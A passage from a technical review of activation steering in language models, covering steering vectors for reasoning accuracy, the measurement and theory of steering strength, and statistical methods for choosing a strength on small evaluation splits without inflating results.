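Two controls suggest that the steering vectors did not control correctness. Steering randomly chosen heads did about as well as steering the heads that best separated correct from incorrect traces. If the vectors controlled correctness, reversing them should have reversed their effects, but it did not do so consistently. The edits did change the length of the traces and the amount of backtracking, so they were not too weak to have an effect. Steering before every move, instead of only the first, changed more answers,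 but mostly for the worse.

The result is good evidence against a large benefit but not against a small one. Steering corrected five answers and spoiled four, a net gain of 0.4 points with a standard error of about 1.2 points. This is consistent with a true gain of 2 points, similar to the gains Chen, Liu and colleagues found in much larger models. Nwadike and colleagues also compared strengths on only 16 validation puzzles per setting, too few to find the best strength reliably.

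### What a 3-million-parameter model can show

The model is small enough to make an exhaustive search practical, so Nwadike and colleagues could test many combinations of position, component and method, each of which required new solutions to hundreds of puzzles. They also knew everything the model had seen in training, so the probes could not have succeeded by detecting memorised benchmark answers. The experiment is a clear counterexample to the idea that any direction that predicts correctness can also produce it.

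The small-model result can't establish how often this happens in large reasoning models, because the small model learned only one task in one format. A large model has learned many ways to approach a problem, along with habits such as excessive checking, and steering might help by shifting the balance between them. SEAL's vector, for example, represents a style of working rather than correctness. Nwadike and colleagues reply that if such a change improves accuracy, optimising a vector for correctness should find it. But their optimisation kept the model's earlier reasoning fixed and rewarded only the final expression, so it had no direct signal about whether a different search would have been better.

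The gap between reading and steering does appear in larger models. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, on tasks with one-token answers. A trained probe identified the relevant concept with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect. Steering worked at later layers, where the model's final matrix could already turn the activation into the right word. With the prompt "Big Ben is located in", adding a vector for Paris at layer 22 produced "the heart of Paris, France", but steering at layer 13 had no effect.

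According to Billa, a vector works when the final matrix converts it into a higher logit for the intended word. This makes sense when the answer is one word, such as "Paris", but no single word stands for a correct chain of thought.

### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

Additive vectors trained with reinforcement learning can greatly improve reasoning. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) added one vector to the output of every layer and kept the original weights fixed. The model attempted each training problem several times, and training adjusted the vectors to make the correct attempts more likely. The table compares this with full fine-tuning by the same method. Each model was trained on problems from the same source as the test.

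| Model | GSM8K: no training | Vectors only | Full fine-tuning | MATH-500: no training | Vectors only | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 78.9 | 1.5 | 51.4 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 86.5 | 28.7 | 65.3 | 70.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 76.5 | 0.8 | 22.1 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 32.5 | 50.8 | 52.4 |

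The vectors recovered most of the gain from full fine-tuning in every case, and on MATH-500 the smallest model did better with vectors alone. But the scores near zero are misleading, because the grader only accepted answers in a particular box format, which models without instruction training rarely use. Much of their improvement may come from learning the format. The last row is more convincing, because that model already scored 66.0% on GSM8K.

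*Small Vectors, Big Effects*, a follow-up by Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), examines how the vectors work. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 14.3% before training, 42.9% with vectors at every layer and 43.8% with full fine-tuning, all when sampling at a temperature of 1.0. The untrained model scored 24.8% when it always chose the most probable token, so changing the sampling settings alone gives more than a third of the gain.

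The team also trained vectors one layer at a time. The last-layer vector raised the score to 29.4%, mainly by making the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt instead gave about 75% of that gain.

The best single-layer vector, in the middle of the model, reached 40.1% accuracy, far more than the opening word could account for. Sinii and colleagues don't yet know how the middle-layer vectors work. Some vectors also helped related models. Those trained on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the instruction-tuned version 55% of the gain it got from its own vectors, though vectors from the mathematics version made it worse.

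These results show that useful directions exist, but not that averaging activations will find them. Reinforcement learning rewards whole solutions that the model writes while the vectors are active, so it can find changes that help many steps later. Unlike SEAL, this method requires training. The original weights stay fixed, but each update to the vectors in the second study used 128 problems with known answers and 16 attempts at each. None of the models in the two studies was a large reasoning model before training, so it's unclear how much similar vectors would improve one.

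### Do "reasoning features" track reasoning?

Sparse autoencoders are another way to find directions, and researchers often call the resulting features reasoning features. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested that description in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, using 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B was one of the models. For each combination, they took the 100 features whose activity differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text.

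The first test was to insert a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature into ordinary web text. A feature that tracks reasoning shouldn't respond to these words alone, but between 45% and 90% of the features did, depending on the model and the set of reasoning texts. For the distilled Llama model, the figure was 77% with one set of texts and 59% with another.

The second test covered 248 of the features that had passed the first. Gemini 3 Pro proposed a description of what each feature detected, then wrote non-reasoning text that should activate the feature and paraphrases of real reasoning that should not. It found counterexamples of both kinds for every feature. Many of the features responded to stock phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

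Ma and colleagues suggest that sparsity itself favours such features. Many sparse autoencoders are trained with a penalty on active features. In a simple model, this penalty reduces every feature's amount by a fixed threshold and sets amounts below the threshold to zero. Suppose the activation for a piece of reasoning contains a cue, such as the word "wait", with an amount of 1. The rest of the reasoning has the same total size but is spread over 100 directions, with a typical amount of 0.1 in each. With a threshold of 0.2, the cue keeps an amount of 0.8, while about 95% of the other amounts become zero. The autoencoder therefore represents the cue much better than the rest of the reasoning.

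The tests are strict. Perhaps few features of any kind would pass them, because an opponent can see each feature's activity and has up to ten rounds to find exceptions. The tests also apply only to single features, so a combination of features could still track reasoning. A feature could also improve accuracy without tracking reasoning. For example, a vector that only makes a model write "wait" may lead it to check its work and find a mistake.

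In their own small steering experiment, Ma and colleagues strengthened three features, one at a time, in Gemma-3-12B-Instruct. Accuracy on AIME problems was 26.7% without steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with the three features. On GPQA it fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Two of the GPQA scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that steering stopped the model from giving usable answers. They tested only one strength, adding twice each feature's highest activity on the reasoning texts, so weaker steering might have lowered accuracy less.

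## What does a given strength mean, and what happens as it grows?

Ma and colleagues steered each feature at twice its highest natural activity, a setting that could be gentle in one model and destructive in another. Most published values of α are just as hard to interpret. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses α between −0.2 and 0.2, Zhuang and colleagues use −100, and Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, go up to 1,000. We can't tell from these values which edit is strongest, because they have no common unit.

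### Relative strength

The edit h′ = h + αv moves the activation by |α| times the length of v, and only some methods scale v to length 1 first. The effect also depends on the length of h, so a better measure is the relative strength:

relative strength = ‖αv‖ / ‖h‖

The double bars mean the length of a vector. If v has length 1 and α is 20, the relative strength is 0.2 where activations have length 100, but only 0.05 where they have length 400.

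This ratio matters because every layer rescales the steered activation to a standard size before using it. If v is perpendicular to h, rescaling shrinks the original activation to 98% of its former size at a relative strength of 0.2, 89% at 0.5, 71% at 1, and 20% at 5.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's settings look much more alike on this scale. They steered three models along directions from sparse autoencoders and chose the range of α for each model to suit its activations. The table shows the average activation length over the prompt.

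| Model | Largest α in the main range | Activation length | Relative strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1,000 | 1,577 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 400 | 772 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 35 | 0.29 |

A hundredfold difference in α becomes roughly a twofold difference in relative strength.

*The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025) found that activation length within Llama-3.1-8B grows roughly in proportion to the layer number, so a steering vector of fixed length is about half as strong, relative to the activations, at layer 30 as at layer 15. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports that activation length also grows with model size.

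Several papers therefore set the relative strength directly. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) uses a multiple of the average activation length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses a fraction of each token's own activation length, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

The choice between these two makes little difference if all activations at a layer have similar lengths. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, found similar lengths in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with a standard deviation of 2.5 to 7.3% of the mean. But they compared only the last token of each text. In Qwen3-1.7B, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found an average length of 1,577 over prompt tokens but only about 840 over generated tokens. An α of 1,000 is therefore a relative strength of 0.63 on the prompt and 1.2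 on the answer. The figure for the answer is more relevant for a large reasoning model, which generates far more tokens than it is given.

Another option is to measure the push against the steering vector's original length. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a vision-language model towards fear, activations have lengths of about 244 to 391 and the difference-of-means vectors have lengths of 33 to 59. At α = 1, the unscaled vector moves the average neutral activation exactly to the average fearful one, at a relative strength of about 0.14. A push as long as the activation itself would be about seven times larger. SEAL's α = 1.0 also adds exactly one difference of means, but it would not if the vector were scaled to length 1.

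Two edits with the same relative strength can have very different effects. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen pushed Qwen3-1.7B away from three features at once, which were linked to philosophy, self-description and wonder. The model filled 7 of 72 answers with placeholder text, even when asked for a soup recipe. Random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount caused this in only 6 of 2,400 answers.

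### A theory of steering strength

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) work out what α does in a transformer simple enough to analyse exactly, with no attention and no stack of layers. The model stores one vector for each context in the training data, and a matrix converts that vector into logits. The vocabulary is divided into separate groups, each representing one concept. Every context contains tokens from a single group, and a token is more likely to follow a context from its own group. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly.

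The steering vector is the difference of means between contexts that have the target concept and contexts that don't. Adding αv changes the probability p(z) of each possible next token z to

p_α(z) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) exp(αM(z′))

M(z) is the average log-probability of token z after contexts with the concept, minus the same average after contexts without it. M is positive for tokens that belong to the target concept and negative for all others. The formula resembles the attention edit with γ, except that each token has its own multiplier, exp(αM(z)).

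Suppose the target concept is joy and there are three possible next tokens: "table" (M = −1), "happy" (M = 1) and "ecstatic" (M = 2). The formula gives these probabilities, in percent:

| α | "table" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Either joyful word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 49 |
| 2 | 9 | 50 | 41 | 91 |
| 3 | 1 | 31 | 69 | 99 |
| 5 | 0 | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The probability of "happy" rises and then falls as α grows, although it is a joyful word. A token becomes more likely only while its M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. That average rises with α, so it eventually exceeds every M except the highest. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens follow this bump-shaped curve, and that tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower α than tokens inside it. The probability of the concept as a whole keeps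 rising in an S-shaped curve.

They also study cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next, so lower is better. Near α = 0, steering raises it by approximately

½ α² × (average variance of M)

If we assume perfect training, the model already predicts its data as well as possible, so a small push in either direction makes its predictions worse. The damage therefore has no term proportional to α. For small α it grows with α², so doubling α quadruples the damage.

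A real model attempting a competition problem has imperfect probabilities. By the same formula, the slope of its cross-entropy at α = 0 is then the average M of the tokens the model expects minus the average M of the correct tokens. If the correct tokens have the higher average, the slope is negative and a small increase in α lowers cross-entropy. The theorem is therefore compatible with steering that improves accuracy on a particular task.

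In a full transformer, each layer rescales its input, so the layers' own contributions stay limited while αv keeps growing with α. When α is very large, only the direction of v matters after the final rescaling, so the model gives the same next-token probabilities whatever the prompt, and cross-entropy levels off.

### What the experiments confirmed

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B. They steered towards 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. The bump-shaped curves appeared across models and concepts. At α = 200, the most probable tokens usually fitted the concept. For mathematics, they included "algebra" and "Pythagorean". Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was lowest near α = 0 in every model, and levelled off at large α.

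The predicted S-shaped curve for concepts was less reliable, though it held more often than it failed. Curves were cleaner for joy than for lying, and steering at early layers gave erratic results. Some irregularities came from the other language model used to judge whether each answer expressed the concept. It counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil until it got stricter instructions.

In another test, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that steering towards evil lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They did not measure accuracy on problems that need a long chain of thought.

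### Cross-entropy is not accuracy

Cross-entropy weights every token in a text equally, but whether a long solution is correct may depend on a few decisions. An edit that makes "wait" less likely should raise cross-entropy on a reasoning model's usual text, yet it may still increase the number of correct answers.

The opposite can also happen, because cross-entropy measures each prediction given correct text that someone else wrote. When a model writes its own chain of thought, errors accumulate. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an error the model never recovers from, a 200-token answer avoids such errors 98% of the time, but a 10,000-token chain avoids them only 37%.

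In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) found a gap of this kind in four ordinary chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The steering vectors targeted seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal. For each one, Raj chose the most effective strength that kept the estimated drop in score on three multiple-choice benchmarks within 3 points, after allowing for sampling error. At these strengths, perplexity (the exponential of cross-entropy) on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average, but accuracy on GSM8K fell by an average of 10.2 points. Each GSM8K test had only 64 questions, so the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction.

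The increase in cross-entropy had a rank correlation of 0.82 with relative strength. Relative strength therefore predicts general damage well, although cross-entropy is a poor measure of how much of that damage affects the mathematics.

### Why accuracy often rises and then falls

A small edit mostly affects close decisions. Suppose it changes the gap between two tokens' logits by 0.1. A 50–50 choice becomes 52.5 to 47.5 and a 99–1 choice becomes 98.9 to 1.1, so few tokens change. If the gap changes by 1, the even choice becomes 73 to 27, while the confident one is still 97 to 3. That could change whether the model rechecks a step but leave its arithmetic intact. If the gap changes by 4, the 99–1 choice becomes 64 to 36, and the model starts to make mistakes on digits and symbols it was rightly sure of.

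A large edit can also push activations outside the range that later layers received during training, which makes their output unpredictable. The model often starts repeating itself, and because it reads its own output, bad text makes more bad text likely. Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, saw this in an art installation where Llama-3.2-3B continued a sea story indefinitely. Without any intervention, the next passage was acceptable 82% of the time after ten acceptable passages, but 28% after ten degenerate ones.

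Several studies of reasoning have found a rise followed by a fall:

- *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) tested strengths from 0 to 0.5 on Llama-3.2-1B. Accuracy on GSM8K and a set of commonsense questions rose at moderate strengths and began to fall by 0.5.
- In *SPARK* (2026), an α of 0.5 raised Llama-3.1-8B's MATH-500 score from 45.6% to 48.4%. Larger Qwen3 models tolerated stronger steering than smaller ones, but DeepSeek-R1's accuracy collapsed as its answers became long and unstable.
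- *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026) uses a trained function to move the activations. Accuracy peaked at strengths of 0.85 to 1.15, and at 2.0 it often fell back towards the unsteered level, although answers were still shorter.

Accuracy doesn't always rise at first as the steering strength α increases. *VERS* (2026) steers reasoning models to write shorter answers, and on hard competition problems this lowered estimated accuracy at every model size tested. A 1.7-billion-parameter model lost 7.0 points at α = 1.0 and still lost 5.6 at α = 0.5. At α = 2, a 235-billion-parameter model looped so often that 39% of its answers hit the token limit.

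Accuracy doesn't always fall at high strengths. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), models had to choose the right software tool from a list. Eight instruction-tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters reached high accuracy at α between 0.5 and 1.0, and their accuracy did not decline at the higher strengths tested. Choosing a tool takes only a few tokens, so errors have little chance to build up.

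The best strength for one goal may be far too high for another. Dalili and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B towards truthfulness, which raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 43.0% to 67.6%. The same setting cut GSM8K accuracy from 48.7% to 0.6%. Their method rotates activations without changing their length, so over-steering can occur even when the length is fixed.

Automatic checks can miss degenerate text, which is a problem for methods like Fang and colleagues' that set the strength by watching for repetition. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found settings where standard checks for loops and length detected no degeneration, even though word variety was a third of its normal level.

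### The Eiffel Tower Llama

Louapre's study shows in detail how narrow the useful range of strengths can be, though it steers a model towards a concept rather than changing how it reasons. Louapre, a researcher at Hugging Face, wanted to reproduce Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic made its model constantly bring up the Golden Gate Bridge. The study instead steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards the Eiffel Tower, using a sparse autoencoder feature scaled to length 1 at layer 15.

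Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it mentioned the tower, whether it followed the instruction and how fluently it read. Below α = 5, steering had almost no effect. Between 5 and 10, the steered model mentioned the tower more often but followed instructions less well and wrote less fluently. Above 10, it mentioned the tower less often and produced strings such as "E E E E E".

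The best strength was α = 8.5, about half the usual activation length at that layer. But the best value depended on the prompt, and no single α worked well for both "Who are you?" and a request for business ideas. When asked "Who are you?", the model described itself as a large metal structure at α = 8 and wrote gibberish at 11. When it was asked for business ideas, steering had no obvious effect at 8, and the model clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

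The result also depended on Louapre's choice to combine the three scores with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any score is zero. An ordinary average would have favoured no steering, since the unsteered model was already fluent and followed instructions. Even at the best strength, steering had an average harmonic mean of only 0.44 over 400 prompts, compared with 1.67 for telling the model to mention the tower.

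Half the activation length is not a general recommendation. Getting a model to mention the Eiffel Tower in an answer about business requires overriding what it would normally write. An edit meant to improve a solution has to leave most of it intact, so it may need a much lower strength.

### Layers and tokens

The best strength also depends on where the edit happens. Raj first tested every layer at α = −1 and α = 1, then tried nine strengths at each of nine neighbouring layers, and finally chose the layer, then the strength. Raj chose layers 11 to 13 of 32 in Llama 2 and 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5. Because α = 1 is a different relative strength at each layer, the first scan may be biased towards layers where the edit is relatively larger.

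Even at the same relative strength, steering can have different effects at different layers. In another experiment, Raj fixed the relative strength at 0.20 and measured how much steering one behaviour changed the probability of showing the others. The average change was about 0.036 at 42% of the model's depth, but 0.006 to 0.016 at the six other depths tested.

*Look Before You Steer* (2026) found a more abrupt difference between layers 22 and 24 of a 2-billion-parameter model. The method multiplies its coefficient by the layer's activation length, which was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. With the same coefficients, the push was therefore about 2.5 times as large at layer 24, although it was the same size relative to the activations. Steering at layer 24 made the text incoherent. One possible reason is that very few layers remain after it to compensate for the edit.

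Edits at several layers can add up because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers added. Adding the same vector at two layers shifts the activations roughly twice as far by the second layer. Vectors that point in different directions add up to less. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added three unit vectors at one layer of Qwen3-1.7B, each with a coefficient of 500, the combined vector had a length of 955, compared with 1,500 if all three had pointed the same way.

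The effect of a given α also depends on how many tokens are edited. In a 3,000-token answer with 60 thinking steps, SEAL edits about 60 tokens, while a method that steers at every token, such as TGAS, edits all 3,000. Edits also affect later tokens through attention, so when every token is edited, each new token is changed both directly and by the earlier edits. An α that works at blank lines may therefore be far too strong when applied at every token.

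Nwadike and colleagues found that the number of problems that got worse rose most when they steered both before and after each move in their number puzzles. Changing the strength did not make the results more reliable.

Because of these interactions, researchers often need to search over combinations of settings. Wei and colleagues tested layer-strength pairs and discarded any that made the text incoherent. Nine layers, nine strengths and two choices of which tokens to edit already give 162 combinations to compare.

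## How is one strength chosen on a small split, and how far can the choice be trusted?

If a researcher compares 162 combinations on a small set of problems, at least one will nearly always beat the unsteered model, even if none of them helps. The researcher can't prevent such lucky wins during the search, but a good procedure keeps them from inflating the reported result.

### The procedure

1. Divide the problems into three sets: one for building the intervention, one (the development split) for choosing its strength and one for testing it.
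2. Write down the strengths to try, including no steering (α = 0 or γ = 1), the rule for choosing among them and the rule for breaking ties. Fix the prompt, sampling temperature, token limit and number of answers per problem as well.
3. Build the vector, or select the heads, from the first set.
4. Run every strength on the development split and apply the rule.
5. Lock the choice.
6. Run the chosen strength and the unsteered model once on the test set, and report both scores whatever they are.

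Cai and colleagues did much the same when they chose their settings on 60 problems and evaluated them once on 280 others.

The simplest rule is to choose the strength with the highest accuracy. Ties are common because accuracy on 60 problems changes in steps of 1.7 points. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to declare in advance how they will break ties. Their advice is for methods that sample many answers and pick one, but it applies equally well here. A sensible tie-break is to choose the strength closest to no steering. For attention weights, that means comparing γ on a log scale, since halving and doubling a weight shift its attention score by the same amount in opposite directions.

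Keeping the sampling settings constant matters because they can affect accuracy as much as steering does. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing only the temperature moved a model's accuracy by up to 15 points. If the sweep and the test use different temperatures, the best strength may differ between them.

In the last step, the researcher can sample several answers per problem but should check the result only once. If they try another strength after seeing a disappointing score, they are using the test set as a second development split.

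### How leakage gets in

Data leakage happens when information about the test problems influences choices that should come before the test. Suppose a researcher samples five solutions to each problem, then assigns the solutions at random to two equal sets. All five solutions to a problem land in the same set one time in 16, so about 94% of the problems have solutions in both sets. Zhuang and colleagues' classifier showed that activations carry information about a problem's subject, so a vector built from solutions to a problem may work better on that problem than on new ones.

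If the building data and the development split overlap, the researcher may choose a poor strength, but a test set that overlaps with neither will still give an unbiased score for it. Overlap between the building data and the test set may make the score too high. Researchers can prevent both kinds of overlap by assigning each problem to a set before generating any solutions and keeping reworded or renumbered versions of a problem in the same set.

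The other common mistake is to run the sweep on the test set and report the best score. Zhuang and colleagues' comparisons of strengths on MATH-500 and Li, Wang and colleagues' search on GSM8K both carry this risk. Researchers can still plot a sensitivity curve on the test set, provided they fixed the strength beforehand and report the score at that strength.

### Two documented procedures

Two recent steering studies describe their tuning in enough detail to follow step by step. Neither concerns reasoning accuracy.

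*Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria et al., 2026) steered Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B to agree less with users' opinions. The researchers compared ready-made vectors for roles such as "Skeptic" with a vector built for this purpose from about 2,000 pairs of answers in other datasets. They evaluated the vectors on 300 philosophy questions, each with two possible answers. Gemma favoured option A 93% of the time, so they showed every question with its answers in both orders and kept the two versions on the same side of the split.

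The team used half the questions for tuning. They tried strengths of 0, ±500, ±1,000, ±2,000 and ±5,000 for Gemma, and a tenth of those values for Qwen, because its activations are smaller. At each nonzero strength, they compared the vector's effect with the average effect of ten random vectors, and picked the strength where the two differed most in the expected direction. They repeated this with five tuning seeds, kept the most frequent choice and tested it with three other seeds. At the chosen strength, the Skeptic vector reduced Gemma's rate of agreement by 9.6 percentage points, compared with 8.9 for the purpose-built vector.

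Comparing against random vectors is useful because it favours strengths where the direction matters over strengths where a push in any direction would have the same effect. But the rule could never select zero, even though zero was in the grid, and it ignored whether the text still made sense. For one role vector on Qwen, it locked a strength at which the model repeated itself endlessly.

There was also some leakage between the tuning and test sets. Within each seed, no question appeared in both halves, but 18 to 22 of each seed's 150 test questions also appeared in another seed's tuning set. Since the locked strength depended on all five tuning seeds, those questions slightly influenced it. Kelkar and colleagues disclose the overlap but don't measure its effect, which is probably minor because the grid had only eight nonzero values and most of the test questions were new.

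Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, steered three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters towards the values of four countries. They wrote 600 dilemmas with two options each and set aside 300 for testing. They built a preliminary vector from 180 of the others and used the remaining 120 to choose α between 0 and 0.6, picking the value that brought the model's answers closest to the country's position in a real survey of values. They then rebuilt the vector on all 300 non-test dilemmas and ran the test with the same α.

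Rebuilding the vector makes it less noisy without using any test data, but Dang and colleagues chose α for the earlier vector. They don't scale their vectors to length 1, so averaging over 300 examples instead of 180 should shrink the random part of the vector and leave the useful part about the same length. The old α should therefore still be about right. They chose the layers using all 300 training examples, including the 120 they later used to choose α, which could have biased the choice of α slightly but not the test results.

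Measurement was easier in both studies than it is in a reasoning study. They read the probabilities of two answers directly from the model, so each question gave a precise number after one short computation. A reasoning model has to write thousands of tokens to reach one answer, which is scored as right or wrong and may change on the next run.

### The noise in one score

If a model's true accuracy is p, its score on n problems has a standard error of

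√(p(1 − p) / n)

At 80% accuracy on 60 problems, the standard error is 5.2 points, so a model whose true accuracy is 80% could easily score anywhere from about 70% to 90%. The usual error bar, 1.96 standard errors either way, is unreliable with so few problems, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it below a few hundred. For example, a model that solves all 60 problems gets an error bar of zero, while a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior runs from about 94% to 100%.

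The standard error combines two kinds of noise, which Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls data noise and prediction noise. Data noise comes from which problems happen to be in the set, and prediction noise comes from the random sampling of answers. If the model solves problem i with probability pᵢ, and p is the average of these probabilities, the two parts add up:

p(1 − p) = variance of pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

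The first term on the right is data noise and the second is prediction noise. Wang found that a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p describes the spread of pᵢ well. Under that distribution the two terms are equal, so each contributes about 3.7 of the 5.2 points. (The squares add, not the numbers themselves.)

Averaging several answers to each problem reduces only the prediction noise, which should shrink with the square root of the number of answers. Recent measurements on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 fit this rule. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 2.0 points across 16 evaluations of one model with 8 answers per problem. With 32 answers, the standard deviation should be half that, and *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports 0.7 to 1.2 points for three other models.

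Single runs are a poor basis for choosing between two settings. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* warns that even two sets of five runs on AIME can differ. *ReasonBENCH* (Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) tested 10 prompting and search strategies and 12 models, running each 30 times on six tasks. On one task, which requires combining facts from several documents, a single run of the best strategy beat a single run of its nearest competitor only 77% of the time.

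### The best of ten settings

Suppose ten settings, one of which is no steering, all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the researcher picks the one that scores highest on 60 problems. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest score will average about 88%, which is 1.54 standard errors, or about 8 points, too high.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the same multiplier as 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16. For 162 candidates, the multiplier is about 2.7, which corresponds to 14 points.

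In a real sweep the errors are not independent, because every setting answers the same 60 problems. If the problems happen to be easy, all ten scores rise together and the ranking stays the same. Only the errors that differ between settings can create a false winner. If the errors of any two settings have a correlation of ρ, the expected excess is

1.54 × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

If the ten settings are equally likely to solve any given problem, and data noise and prediction noise are equal, then ρ is 0.5 and the excess falls from 8 points to 5.6. The settings share the data noise, but each has its own prediction noise, so half of the noise variance in a setting's score is specific to that setting. Hu and Tang found a similar share for reworded prompts, where 44 to 60% of the error variance in a candidate's measured gain was specific to that candidate.

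If steering had no effect, a sweep would therefore still show an average gain of 5.6 points over no steering, more than most of the real gains in the earlier tables. Including no steering in the grid offers little protection by itself, since one of the nine steered settings will score highest about nine times in ten. On 500 problems the expected false gain is about 2 points, which is a rough estimate of how much a ten-setting sweep on MATH-500 itself could inflate the reported score.

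If the settings do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Let s be the standard deviation of the settings' true accuracies, and e the standard deviation of the error specific to each setting. In Hu and Tang's model, the real share of the winner's lead over the average setting is

s² / (s² + e²)

If s is 2 points and e is 3.7 points, the share is 23%. The winner would appear to lead the average setting by 6.4 points, but its true lead would be 1.5 points.

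Hu and Tang tested the effect on language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a Qwen2.5 model wrote four new versions, scored them on a fixed set of problems and kept the best if it beat the current version. With 16 problems, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on that set than on 600 new problems. With 256 problems, the difference was 1 to 5 points. These loops reused the same problems for many rounds, so they probably inflated scores more than a single sweep over strengths would.

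A gain on a small split can also hide a drop in accuracy on new problems. In a smaller experiment, Qwen3.5-4B revised an instruction that already worked well, using 16 question-classification problems. The score on those problems rose by 12.5 points, but accuracy on new ones fell by 2.2 points.

### Comparing answers problem by problem

A better way to compare two settings is to look at which answers changed. Suppose steering turns 5 wrong answers into right ones and 2 right answers into wrong ones, out of 60. The net gain is 3 problems, or 5 percentage points. The other 53 problems don't help decide which setting is better, because both settings did equally well on them.

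If steering made no difference, each of the seven changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 5 to 2 is

2 × (21 + 7 + 1) / 128 ≈ 0.45

where 21, 7 and 1 are the numbers of ways to get five, six and seven improvements out of seven changes. Doubling counts equally uneven splits in the other direction. This is the exact sign test, and a p-value of 0.45 means that the gain is well within what chance would produce.

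Under the same assumptions as before, two runs of the unsteered model would disagree on about ten of the 60 problems, so seven changes is not a large number.

The test also limits how small a gain a single run on a split of this size can detect. A gain of five problems is most convincing when steering corrects five answers and spoils none, and even then the p-value is 0.06. For a p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold, steering must solve at least six more problems, a gain of 10 points.

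Pairing still makes the comparison more precise. If the unsteered model solved 48 problems and the steered model 51, treating the two scores as if they came from different problem sets gives the difference a standard error of 6.9 points. Using the seven changes gives 4.4. Wang works out a similar case for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, at 50% accuracy:

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
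|---|---|---|
| Separate problem sets, one answer each | 6 points | 11 points |
| Separate problem sets, many answers each | 4 | 8 |
| Same problems, one answer each | 4 | 8 |
| Same problems, many answers each | 1–2 | 2–4 |

When a model answers each problem several times, a setting's score on that problem is the fraction of answers that are correct. *KACE* (2026), a study of prompts for mathematics, compares such scores with a sign-flip test. The test takes the difference between two settings' scores on each problem, reverses the signs of those differences in every possible combination, and counts how often the overall gain is at least as large as the observed one.

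These p-values are not valid for the strength that wins the sweep on the development split. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm for one setting chosen in advance. With ten independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Testing every setting on the same problems lowers that figure, but it stays well above 5%. The test is valid when the locked strength is evaluated on new problems.

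### Remedies and what they cost

The table compares several designs at 80% accuracy, assuming that the settings' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points and that prediction noise is the only noise that differs between settings. Both leads are in points above the average setting.

| Settings | Problems | Answers per problem | Total answers | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's real lead |
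|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 1 | 600 | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 60 | 2 | 600 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 60 | 4 | 2,400 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
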